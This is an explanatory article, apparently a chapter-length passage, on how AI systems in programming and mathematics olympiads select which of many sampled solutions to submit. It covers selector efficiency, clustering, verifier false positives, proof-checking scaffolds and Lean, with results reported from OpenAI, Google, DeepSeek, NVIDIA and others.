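At the IOI, the selector must also divide 50 submissions among a problem's subtasks. Handling the subtasks separately lets the system earn points from a program like B. B runs out of time on lists of 200,000 numbers and prints nothing, so GenCluster would remove B's cluster for the 70-point subtask but keep B in the pool for the 30-point subtask.

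Like o1-ioi, GenCluster starts with the hardest subtask and moves on once a program earns full marks. Within a subtask, it submits one program from each cluster in ranked order. In the invented problem, if the system submits A first, it solves both subtasks with one submission. If the pool does not contain A, the system can still earn 30 points by submitting B.

IOI 2025 allowed 50 submissions per problem, or about eight per subtask, although subtasks solved early leave more for the rest. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, GenCluster ranked the cluster containing the best available program in its top 50. That is a good result from 5,000 programs, but a cluster ranked 40th may never get a submission.

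### Measuring a selector

A contest score alone does not show how good a selector is, since a weak selector with excellent candidates can beat a strong selector with poor ones. Selector efficiency corrects for this by comparing the score with those of random choice and oracle selection from the same pool:

selector efficiency = (selected − random) / (oracle − random)

Random choice has an efficiency of 0 and oracle selection has an efficiency of 1. The scores for random choice, oracle selection and the system's own selection method must all use the same candidates and submission budget.

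Suppose a system can submit one of the ten invented programs to solve the subtask with short lists. Only A and B are correct, so a random choice succeeds 20% of the time. An oracle always succeeds. Filtering on the example and then choosing at random succeeds 25% of the time, so its efficiency is (25 − 20)/(100 − 20), or about 6%. Choosing from the largest cluster never succeeds, so its efficiency is (0 − 20)/(100 − 20), or −25%. A tournament that puts A first has an efficiency of 100%.

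Samadi and colleagues tried several selectors on the same 5,000 programs per subtask, so the differences in score come from selection alone. The efficiencies in the table are calculated from those scores.

| Selector | IOI 2025 score | Selector efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 | −11% |
| Random choice | 300.10 | 0% |
| Majority vote | 314.22 | 7% |
| GenCluster | 446.75 | 74% |
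| Oracle | 499.51 | 100% |

GenCluster beat random choice by almost 147 points and was the only real selector in the table to pass the gold threshold of 438.3. It passed by 8.45 points in a single run, so the gold medal is much less certain than the advantage over random choice. The oracle submitted every candidate, with no limit, but a perfect selector could reach the same score with 50 submissions, since no problem had more than 12 subtasks.

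Samadi and colleagues generated equally large pools with three other open models. Those pools had oracle scores of 351 to 424 points, too low for any selector to have won gold.

Selection becomes harder as the pool grows. GenCluster scored about 3 points below the oracle with 50 candidates per subtask, and 53 points below it with 5,000. Going from 1,000 candidates to 5,000 raised the oracle's score by 57 points but GenCluster's by only 29.

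Efficiency figures from different contests are hard to compare. Li and colleagues report results for Codex on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, where a system could submit one program. On the introductory problems, a random sample was correct 4.14% of the time and a sample chosen from 1,000 after filtering was correct 22.78% of the time, while 25.02% of the problems had at least one correct program among the 1,000. Simple filtering therefore had an efficiency of 89%, higher than GenCluster's at the IOI. But the APPS problems are much easier, and their tests are weak enough that many wrong programs pass, so a program that passes the examples has a good chance of passing the remaining tests.

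The score also depends on the baseline. Zhou and colleagues use a measure of the same form, called normalized helpfulness, but their baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, instead of random choice. Greedy answers were usually better than random samples, so random choice scored −0.193 on their scale, averaged over mathematics, programming and following instructions. The best judge scored 0.177, which would be an efficiency of roughly 31% with random choice as the baseline. None of the ten judges they tried, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, reliably improved on greedy decoding in programming. GenCluster's results suggest that newer reasoning models can do much better, though GenCluster also used clustering and had 50 submissions per problem instead of one.

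### Why cluster size worked for AlphaCode but not for GenCluster

Samadi and colleagues also tried ranking clusters by size, as AlphaCode had done, and scored about the same as with random choice. Majority voting did slightly better. It counted how many programs gave each output for each test input, and preferred clusters whose outputs were common. In the invented set, it would make the same mistake as ranking by size. Five of the eight surviving programs print 6 for the list −2, 5, 1. For −3, −1, −2, two print −1 and three print 0. The outputs of C, D and E therefore get eight votes (5 + 3), and those of A and B get seven (5 + 2).

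Ranking by size works when the correct cluster is larger than most of the wrong ones. AlphaCode could submit from ten clusters, so the correct one only had to be among the ten largest. The example tests had already removed 99% of the samples, which made correct programs up to a hundred times more common among those left. The wrong programs that survived also had less in common with each other, since many had passed a small example by luck.

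Samadi and colleagues attribute the failure at the IOI to the contest's difficulty, because the model rarely writes a correct program for the hardest subtasks. If 5 of 5,000 programs are correct and 50 different mistakes each occur more than five times, the correct cluster ranks below 50th by size. The system would probably run out of submissions before reaching it. GenCluster also did not get the same help from example tests, because it discarded only answers without a program that compiled and clusters that printed nothing on some input. A stronger model may make the problem worse if its wrong programs are plausible and share the same subtle flaw.

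A pairwise judge can rank a cluster of one program above a cluster of 500 because the ranking depends on the code, not on how many samples agree. This is the tournament's main advantage on problems where correct answers are rare.

### Longest reasoning as a selector

In GenCluster's comparison, choosing the programs with the longest reasoning did worse than choosing at random, but other systems have used almost the same rule with success. o3's selector submitted the 50 samples that had used the most compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar selector for the IOI. It started with 500 candidates per problem, removed programs that failed the sample tests or were too long, used a model to remove answers that contained an admission of failure, and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. Ficek and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported a gold-medal score at IOI 2025.

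A gold medal doesn't show that choosing by reasoning length beat random choice, since a strong model can score well with a mediocre selector. But the results may also be compatible. Models reason for a long time both when they check their work carefully and when they are stuck, and DeepSeek filtered out many of the stuck attempts before choosing by length. Within GenCluster's clusters, where all programs gave the same outputs, picking the one with the longest reasoning worked better than picking at random. Length may therefore be useful for choosing among candidates that have passed other checks, but poor for searching a whole pool.

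### General selectors and contest-specific rules

Example tests, behavioural clustering and pairwise comparison would work in almost any programming contest, because they require only a problem statement and a computer to run the programs on. DeepSeek used the same filters for the ICPC as for the IOI, with 32 candidates per problem instead of 500.

Other rules exploit one contest's scoring system. Prompting separately for each subtask, rotating among subtasks and stopping on a subtask once it is solved all depend on the IOI's partial credit and immediate feedback. These rules would be useless at the ICPC, where problems have no subtasks. o1-ioi's developers also tuned the weights in its selector by simulating submissions to earlier IOI problems. At IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues had their model write a scoring script for each problem from its subtask criteria, and used the script to pick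 the last ten submissions from 1,000 candidates.

GenCluster combines general methods with one specific to the IOI. Its advantage over random choice comes largely from clustering and the tournament, which are general. But its model wrote each pool of 5,000 candidates for a single subtask, so even the random selector's 300 points come partly from the IOI's division of problems into subtasks. The 74% efficiency figure does not measure that benefit, because random choice and the oracle share it.

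Even a general selector can overfit the problems its developers used to tune it. Li and colleagues chose the number of test inputs for clustering on their validation problems. With 100,000 samples, clustering added 3.6 percentage points on those problems and 1.9 on the test problems, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Samadi and colleagues studied the number of test inputs and comparisons on the same six IOI problems they used for their main result, so GenCluster might be less efficient on new problems.

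More recent systems rely on the contest's grader for some of the selection. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a system that generates 40 candidates per round for up to 50 rounds on each subtask, and shows the model the official verdicts on earlier submissions. It scored 439.28 at IOI 2025, about one point above the gold threshold. *InfiX-V1* (2026) uses rounds of the same size as GenCorrect's and picks programs that compile, pass the sample tests and differ from one another. Such systems can use a simpler selector, because a poor choice in one round still produces feedback for the next.

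## What happens when the system cannot reliably check its own answers?

After a wrong submission at the IOI, the grader returns a score and the system can try again. Other contests give no verdict until the end, so the system has to rely on its own verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model, to accept or reject each candidate answer. If the verifier rejects a correct candidate, the system can often find another by drawing more samples. Accepting a wrong candidate, called a false positive, does more harm because the system stops searching and submits it.

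### A ceiling that more samples cannot raise

Consider a system that draws samples one at a time and submits the first one its verifier accepts. On a given problem, each sample has a probability p of being correct and accepted, and a probability q of being wrong and accepted. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the system draws again. The chance that the system has submitted a correct answer within k samples is

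p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^k)

The first factor, p/(p + q), is the share of accepted samples that are correct, and it doesn't depend on k. The second factor is the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one sample, which approaches 1 as k grows. The system's accuracy on the problem therefore cannot rise above p/(p + q), however many samples it draws.

With q = 1%, the ceiling is 67% for a model with p = 2% and 98% for a model with p = 60%. Fifty samples from the weaker model include a correct one 64% of the time. But even if the verifier accepts every correct sample, the system submits a correct answer only 52% of the time, a wrong one 26% of the time, and nothing 22% of the time. A model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt would beat the weaker model, however many samples the weaker model draws.

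A better verifier that halves q to 0.5% raises the weaker model's ceiling from 67% to 80%. But a stricter verifier can lower the ceiling. If it rejects half of the correct samples and still accepts the same number of wrong ones, the ceiling drops from 67% to 50%. The ceiling reaches 100% for every p above zero only when q is zero, and rejecting correct samples then only increases the amount of sampling needed.

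The ceiling applies to a single submission. If a contest allows ten submissions, the weaker model's system can submit ten accepted candidates, each with a 67% chance of being correct, and at least one will almost certainly be right. False positives therefore matter most in contests such as the mathematical olympiad, where the system submits one proof per problem.

### Weaker models and incomplete tests

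Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval (the 164 problems on which Chen and colleagues had tested Codex) and MBPP. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier, and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the many additional tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

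Researchers drew at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models included GPT-4o and several from the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families. The less accurate a model was with one sample, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Many of the weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy with one sample, even with unlimited samples of their own.

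The formula alone predicts part of this result. Even if every model had the same q, a weaker model would have a lower p, so wrong programs would make up a larger share of those the verifier accepted. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models also understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, which suggests better tests would remove much of it.

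The researchers also read ten of the false positives. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. False positives also followed instructions about naming and layout less often than correct programs did.

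Test suites can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues checked 122 CodeContests problems that came with Python solutions known to be correct, and on 35 of them at least one of those solutions failed the tests. Some problems had several valid outputs, but the tests accepted only one. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had flaky tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. With 250 attempts per issue, a system has many chances to pass such a test by luck, although removing the affected issues gave similar results.

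### When a wrong answer costs something

A bug in released software can do more harm than a missing feature. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct program a reward of 1 and subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a wrong program that passed the original tests. If no program passed, the reward was 0. They shuffled each model's 200 samples per HumanEval task 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every limit on the number of attempts. They subtracted nothing for computing.

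When a wrong program carried a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the tasks at all.

More attempts can reduce the reward because problems vary in difficulty. The system solves the easy ones within a few samples, so nearly all later samples go to hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. In an invented example, a benchmark has equal numbers of easy problems (p = 60%, q = 1%) and hard problems (p = 0.5%, q = 2%), and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 4.

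| Attempts allowed | Reward per easy problem | Reward per hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.86 | −0.22 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.92 | −0.67 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.92 | −2.15 | −0.62 |

Three attempts are best here. After ten, the system has little left to gain from the easy problems and keeps losing on the hard ones.

Contests usually penalize mistakes much less. At the mathematical olympiad, for example, a worthless proof and a blank page both score zero. It therefore makes sense for a contest system to keep sampling and submit something for every problem. The same settings could be a poor choice for someone who plans to use the answers without checking them.

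The numbers from this experiment probably don't apply to current contest systems. The models date from 2024 or earlier, the tasks are much easier than olympiad problems, and people wrote the tests, whereas a contest system usually has to generate its own, which may be worse. Stroebl and colleagues also did not try letting a model revise a program after it passed. The formula still applies as long as the system draws independent samples and submits the first one that passes.

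### Why voting and reward models stop improving

Many mathematics problems have no tests to run. A system can instead choose the most common final answer, or use a reward model, which is trained to score answers. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from the Llama 3 models and tried three ways of choosing an answer: taking a majority vote, picking the sample with the highest reward score, and taking a vote weighted by each sample's reward score.

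On MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44% between 100 and 10,000 samples, but the largest improvement from any of the three selection methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The test had 128 problems, so the extra samples produced correct answers to about 20 more problems, but the number answered correctly after selection rose by about one.

The accuracy of voting levels off because more samples only make the result of the vote more certain. If the correct answer appears in 30% of samples and one wrong answer in 40%, a vote among thousands of samples is almost always wrong. As the number of samples grows, the score approaches the share of problems on which the correct answer is the most common. A correct answer the model finds once in 5,000 attempts raises coverage but has almost no effect on a vote.

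A reward model could in principle pick out that rare answer. But each additional sample is another chance for the model to score a wrong answer too highly, which may be why this method levelled off at around 100 samples too. Brown and colleagues used a reward model from 2024 with only 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one could do better.

### Choosing one proof at the 2025 olympiad

Proofs are harder to select than final answers. Two correct proofs can use different arguments, so a system cannot just pick the most common one. A single bad step can also invalidate a proof that is several pages long and otherwise correct.

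*MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, because problems from older ones often end up in training data. For the 2025 IMO, each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and selected the most promising one, which human graders then marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% (about 13 of the 42 points), Grok-4 21.4% (about 9) and GPT-5 38.1% (about 16), according to *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025).

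The graders marked only the chosen proofs, so these scores do not show whether the models failed to write good proofs or failed to recognise them. Calculating selector efficiency would require marks for the other 31 proofs.

Even the reported results depend on how one counts the answers. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other models failed to produce a single completely correct solution, while Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* credits Gemini with solving one problem in a "best-of-4 setting". Taking the best of four marked answers adds another round of selection, this time using the graders' marks, which a contestant never has when choosing what to submit.

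Huang and Yang used the same three models on the same problems, but had them check and repair their proofs. Their scaffold works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt stresses rigour and tells it to report partial results if it cannot find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as the verifier. It goes through the proof step by step and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but needs more support.
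4. An optional review removes complaints that are themselves mistaken.
5. The model revises the proof in response to the remaining complaints, and the verifier checks it again.

The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. It rejects a proof that still has serious problems after many revisions, and can start again with a new solution.

The scaffold solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. The second step helped partly because it gave the model more tokens for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per run, which Huang and Yang say is too few for a typical IMO problem, and it nearly always used them all on the first attempt. Drawing 32 separate samples does not help with this, because each sample has the same limit.

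The five checks reduce false positives. If 5% of a model's proofs are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones, only 14% of the proofs that pass one check are correct. If the verifier's errors are independent, five checks raise that to 93%, while still accepting 59% of the correct proofs. But the verifier may miss some flaws every time. If 2% of all proofs contain such a flaw, only 57% of the proofs that pass five checks are correct, and more checks would lower that percentage by rejecting more correct proofs.

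Huang and Yang did not measure their verifier's error rate, but they say from experience that it seldom missed critical errors and that running it again would very likely catch those it did miss. They also say it sometimes flagged gaps a mathematician would ignore. This suggests that the favourable case is closer to the truth, at least for these problems.

The paper argues that GPT-5's rise from 38.1% to about 85.7% isolates the scaffold's contribution, even though the model came out after the olympiad and might have seen the problems. The rise does show that the model could do much more than its best-of-32 score suggested. But the two tests also used different prompts and allocated compute differently, so better selection alone does not explain the gain.

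MathArena later ran a cleaner test of the scaffold, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang had published their code. Gemini scored 94.5% with the scaffold and would have placed third among 434 human participants. Without the scaffold, it scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd.

### What OpenAI and Google disclosed about 2025

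OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 olympiad, enough for gold. OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model. According to the company's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the human contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access. The statement also calls the proofs "hard-to-verify" because they run to several pages. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI said the model was not specific to the IMO and used only general-purpose techniques.

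Google DeepMind disclosed somewhat more about its system, an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that Deep Think explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers. Google also gave the system a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. The president of the IMO confirmed the system's score of 35.

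Neither company said how many proofs its system generated or how it chose which ones to submit. The announcements therefore show that the systems could produce and submit five good proofs, but not how often a single run of either model would have succeeded. Huang and Yang solved the same number of problems with publicly available models, so much of the gap between MathArena's scores and a gold medal could have come from checking and revision.

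### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the 2026 olympiad, as AFP reported in ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, and the companies had to submit their solutions by a deadline, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human intervention and the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

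Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of the three in its family. But the companies' announcements, as the press reported them, don't make clear whether a perfect score came from one proof per problem or from the best of thousands, and the 2025 announcements left the same gap.

Anthropic gave a much fuller account in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a technical report released with the model. It ran the model on the 2026 problems without tools or a scaffold and limited output to 256,000 tokens. The model wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems, and three other models judged every solution against a marking scheme. Anthropic counted a solution as correct only if all three agreed, and all 24 passed.

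Human experts also marked one solution per problem, the first of the four. Anthropic had set this rule in advance, so neither the model nor the company could pick the best one. The experts gave all six solutions full marks, for a total of 42, against a gold threshold of 29. One of the 24 solutions was a replacement, because the original attempt ran out of tokens and Anthropic reran the model at a lower reasoning setting. This is a mild form of selection, based on whether the attempt finished rather than whether it was correct.

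If the 24 verdicts are right, the model's success rate on these problems was very high. A model with an average success rate of 88% would have at most about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 24 attempts. The evidence on any one problem is weaker, since a model that solves a problem half the time would still succeed in all four attempts one time in 16. The experts checked a quarter of the solutions and found no false positives.

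The selector hardly matters for a model this strong on such problems, because the score is already close to perfect and choosing among candidates could add at most a few points. In 2025, by contrast, checking and revision more than doubled the score of each of the three models that Huang and Yang tested.

Selection still matters for cheaper models. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, from Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, describes a test of eight models on the 2026 problems with a model as the judge. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold threshold, at roughly 1/140 of the cost of Claude Fable 5. Cline ran several attempts at each problem and kept the highest graded score, which is oracle selection to the extent that the judge was correct. A contestant who had to choose one of the same candidate proofs for each problem before seeing any marks might well have missed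 gold.

Checking answers also remains difficult in research mathematics. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which the article says is several models combined in an opaque framework, got four or five right. Scientific American reports that IMProofBench, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got six or seven right using the same ChatGPT model, which could consult a "council" that included Claude and Gemini when it got stuck. Some of the systems ran up charges of almost $1,000 at times. A difference of one to three problems out of ten could easily be luck, but it is consistent with outside criticism helping.

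### Proof checkers

Proof checkers bring q close to zero. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results that Lean has already checked. The proof fails if it has a gap, even one that a human grader might overlook.

With Lean, the selector can run the checker on every candidate and submit any that passes. Its score then equals coverage, so any coverage gained by repeated sampling raises the score. One correct proof among 10,000 is enough, although it would lose a majority vote. The checker may reject a good idea that the model wrote down badly, but the system can keep sampling until a proof passes.

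The problem can still be mistranslated into Lean. The checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. If a translator accidentally requires a whole number to be both even and odd, Lean will accept a short proof of any claim about that number, because no such number exists. Sampling more proofs cannot fix this, because they would all be proofs of the same wrong statement. Someone who understands the problem has to compare the formal statement with the original.

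Google DeepMind relied on Lean at the 2024 olympiad, where it solved four of the six problems and reached silver-medal standard. Its system AlphaProof wrote formal proofs, and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, according to a Google statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The 2025 system worked in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit, but its proofs were no longer guaranteed to be correct. Huang and Yang also chose ordinary language, because formal proofs are often long and most mathematicians cannot read them without special training.

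The trade-off is different for new research, which has no answer key or panel of graders. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each.

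With so many attempts, even a small rate of false positives matters. If a checking process let through a wrong proof on 1% of the roughly 3,600 other problems, it would add about 36 false results to the collection. A contest would not penalize these errors, but here other mathematicians might build on them.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs written in Lean, which a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For those, a reader needs to confirm only that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a sign error in one of its steps, but it could not detect a wrong sign in the statement. For the other 400 or so manuscripts, mathematicians have to check the arguments themselves or trust whatever checks OpenAI and its model carried out.

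## How much of the programming contest scores came from the scaffold?

The scaffold's contribution is clearer in programming contests than in mathematics contests, because two developers have published scores for the same model with and without parts of its scaffold. OpenAI did this for its 2024 entry, and NVIDIA did it for models it tested on the 2025 olympiad problems.

The table lists the main results in the order they became public. Nano-CC is Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, the small NVIDIA model mentioned earlier. Ultra-CC is a larger model from the same team, with 550 billion parameters instead of 30 billion.

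| Contest | Model | Samples per problem | Selector | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | Random choice | 50 | 156 |
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | Clustering and scoring | 50 | 213 |
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | None | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| IOI 2024 | o3 | 1,024 | Most test-time compute | 50 | 395.64 |
| IOI 2025 | Several OpenAI models | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Up to 50 | Sixth place |
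| ICPC 2025 | GPT-5 and an experimental model | Undisclosed | The experimental model | 1 on 11 problems, 9 on the last | 12 of 12 problems |
| ICPC 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 10 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder 2026 | Comparable to GPT-5.6 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Several on the hardest problems | 5 of 5 problems |
| IOI 2025, run later | Nano-CC | 1 | None | 1 | 291 |
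| IOI 2025, run later | Nano-CC | 1,000 | Variety, then grader feedback | 50 | 468 |
| IOI 2026 | Ultra-CC | 1,800 | Variety, grader feedback and generated tests | 50 | 535.4 |

### o1-ioi at the 2024 olympiad

After grouping o1-ioi's programs by their outputs, OpenAI's selector scored each program using a trained model's estimate of its quality, its errors on the generated inputs, and its failures on the published example tests. A group's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from that group. The penalty kept the system from using up its submissions on one high-scoring group whose programs were wrong.

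OpenAI had tuned the weights in this formula on earlier IOI problems, so the selector was partly based on past olympiads, though not on the 2024 problems.

With 50 programs chosen at random, o1-ioi would have scored 156 points on average, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. The selector raised this to 213, and submitting 10,000 programs per problem raised it to 362.14. If the last figure is the most that any selector could have scored, the selector's efficiency was

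(213 − 156) / (362.14 − 156) = 57 / 206.14 ≈ 28%

The selector therefore captured about 28% of the available gain, compared with 74% for GenCluster on other problems with another model. The true figure may be lower. If the pool held 10,000 programs for every subtask, 10,000 submissions per problem did not include them all, and a perfect selector might have scored more than 362.14.

o1-ioi missed a bronze medal by four points, so an efficiency of 30% would have been enough. For gold, the selector would have needed almost 99%.

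The selector accounted for 57 of the 213 points. The other 156, earned with randomly chosen submissions, are more than the model would have earned with one attempt per problem. That score still relied on 50 submissions, the best result on each subtask, and samples that the scaffold had prompted for one subtask at a time. OpenAI did not report a single-sample score for the olympiad, so the scaffold's total contribution is unknown.

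OpenAI's simulated Codeforces contests give a more detailed breakdown of the gains. The original o1 had a rating of 1673, and further training in programming raised it to 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the published tests raised the rating to 2092, and the full selector raised it to 2214. The scaffold added 407 points, about three times as many as the extra training.

The simple filter contributed 285 of those 407 points, and clustering, generated tests and learned scoring together contributed the other 122. This split depends on the order in which OpenAI added the parts. Even without the filter, the learned score would probably have given low ranks to many programs that fail an example test, so the later parts might have contributed more if the filter had not come first.

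### Did o3 need a hand-made strategy?

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six olympiad problems, which were newer than the model's training data. o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem, above the gold threshold of 359.71. For this run, OpenAI used a simpler selector that ranked samples by test-time compute. It also dropped the separate prompts for each subtask, so every sample started from the full problem statement.

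Most of o3's improvement over o1-ioi must have come from better candidate programs. With 50 submissions, o3 scored 395.64, which is 33.5 points more than o1-ioi scored with 10,000, and o3 drew far fewer samples. Better selection could have raised o1-ioi to o3's score only if its pool contained good programs that even 10,000 submissions had missed.

OpenAI concluded that the techniques o3 had learned in training more than adequately replaced the hand-made ones, and removed the need for clustering and elaborate selection. The main evidence is that o3 tends to check its programs against slow, simple ones. In one example OpenAI published, a problem about strings of letters, o3 generated random strings of one to four letters using only *a* and *b*, solved each by brute force, and compared the first, middle and last answers with those of its main program. A mismatch would have shown that one of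 the two programs was wrong.

A check like this does within one sample what o1-ioi's scaffold did across thousands. Suppose each program a model writes has an independent 20% chance of being correct, and the model has room to write four in one sample. If the check catches every error, the sample succeeds 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the time. A scaffold that drew four short samples and ran the same check would have the same success rate. The gain appears in the model's single-sample score in the first case and as the scaffold's contribution in the second, although the computing is much the same. The model does have an advantage over the scaffold, because it can use the reason one program failed when writing the next.

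o3 checked its work within each sample, but it still used an outer scaffold that people had designed. They decided to draw 1,024 samples, rank them by test-time compute and submit 50. This strategy is simple and uses almost no knowledge of the IOI, but it gave o3 50 chances at every subtask.

OpenAI did not report what 50 random o3 samples would have scored, so the benefit of ranking by compute is unknown. The benefit may have been small, since choosing the solutions with the longest reasoning did worse than random choice in the GenCluster experiments. There is also no score for o3's candidates with o1-ioi's selector. That score could have shown whether the old methods still helped the new model.

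The results therefore support a narrower claim than OpenAI's, that o3 did not need an elaborate selector to win gold on these problems. They do not show that a single run would have won gold, or that a better selector would not have helped. GenCluster scored almost 147 points more than random choice with gpt-oss-120b, which is also a reasoning model, so hand-written selection strategies can still help a model that has learned to check its work.

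OpenAI also tested its models on ordinary software tasks, without a special selection strategy. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software issues, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. This is further evidence that the model itself had improved a great deal.

### OpenAI and Google in 2025

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system ranked sixth against 330 human contestants at IOI 2025. The system worked within the usual limits of five hours a day and 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI used several general-purpose reasoning models together and had trained none of them for the olympiad. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the best of them was the model that had just reached a gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad.

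In 2024 o1-ioi placed in the 49th percentile, and the 2025 system reached the 98th. OpenAI did not publish the number of samples, the models' single-sample scores or the score from choosing submissions at random, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better selection.

OpenAI disclosed more about the ICPC World Finals a few weeks later, where its system solved all 12 problems. According to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both generated solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. The system's first submission was correct on 11 problems, and its ninth was correct on the hardest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 wrote the 11 correct first answers and the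 experimental model solved the last problem. Both models could compile and test programs but had no internet access.

Repeated submission accounted for one of the 12 problems the system solved. With only one submission per problem, it would have solved 11, the same number as the best human team, and total time would have decided the ranking. Because it solved 12, it would have kept first place even with the 160 minutes that its eight rejected submissions would have added to its total time.

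The 11 correct first answers are harder to interpret. If each candidate had been correct half the time and the system had picked at random, the chance of 11 correct picks would have been 0.05%. At a success rate of 90% per candidate, it would have been 31%. So either GPT-5 was right on nearly every attempt or the experimental model was good at recognising which of GPT-5's programs were correct. OpenAI did not publish the number of candidates or the share that were correct, which would settle the question.

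Rohaninejad said the system used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", which suggests that OpenAI had not written contest-specific code like o1-ioi's. The system must still have had a scaffold, because some software had to run two models, collect their programs and pass them to one of the models to choose from. GPT-5 might not have made 11 correct first submissions if it had had to choose among its own answers.

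Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten of the same 12 problems. It started ten minutes after the human teams and solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Its total time of 677 minutes would have placed it second, ahead of the University of Tokyo, which also solved ten problems but had a total time of 1,116 minutes. Google's ten included one that no university team solved, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts.

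Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, describe a system in which several copies of Gemini propose solutions, run code and tests, and then improve their solutions using all the attempts. They also say that Google trained Gemini to learn from feedback on its results on very hard programming problems. The training and the scaffold therefore targeted the same skill. Google did not publish the number of copies, the number of rounds or the score of a single copy. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were complete and accepted, but it did not review the system that produced them.

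There is no later ICPC result to compare with these. The ICPC has scheduled its 2026 World Finals for April 4 to 9, 2027, in Dubai.

### A small harness at AtCoder

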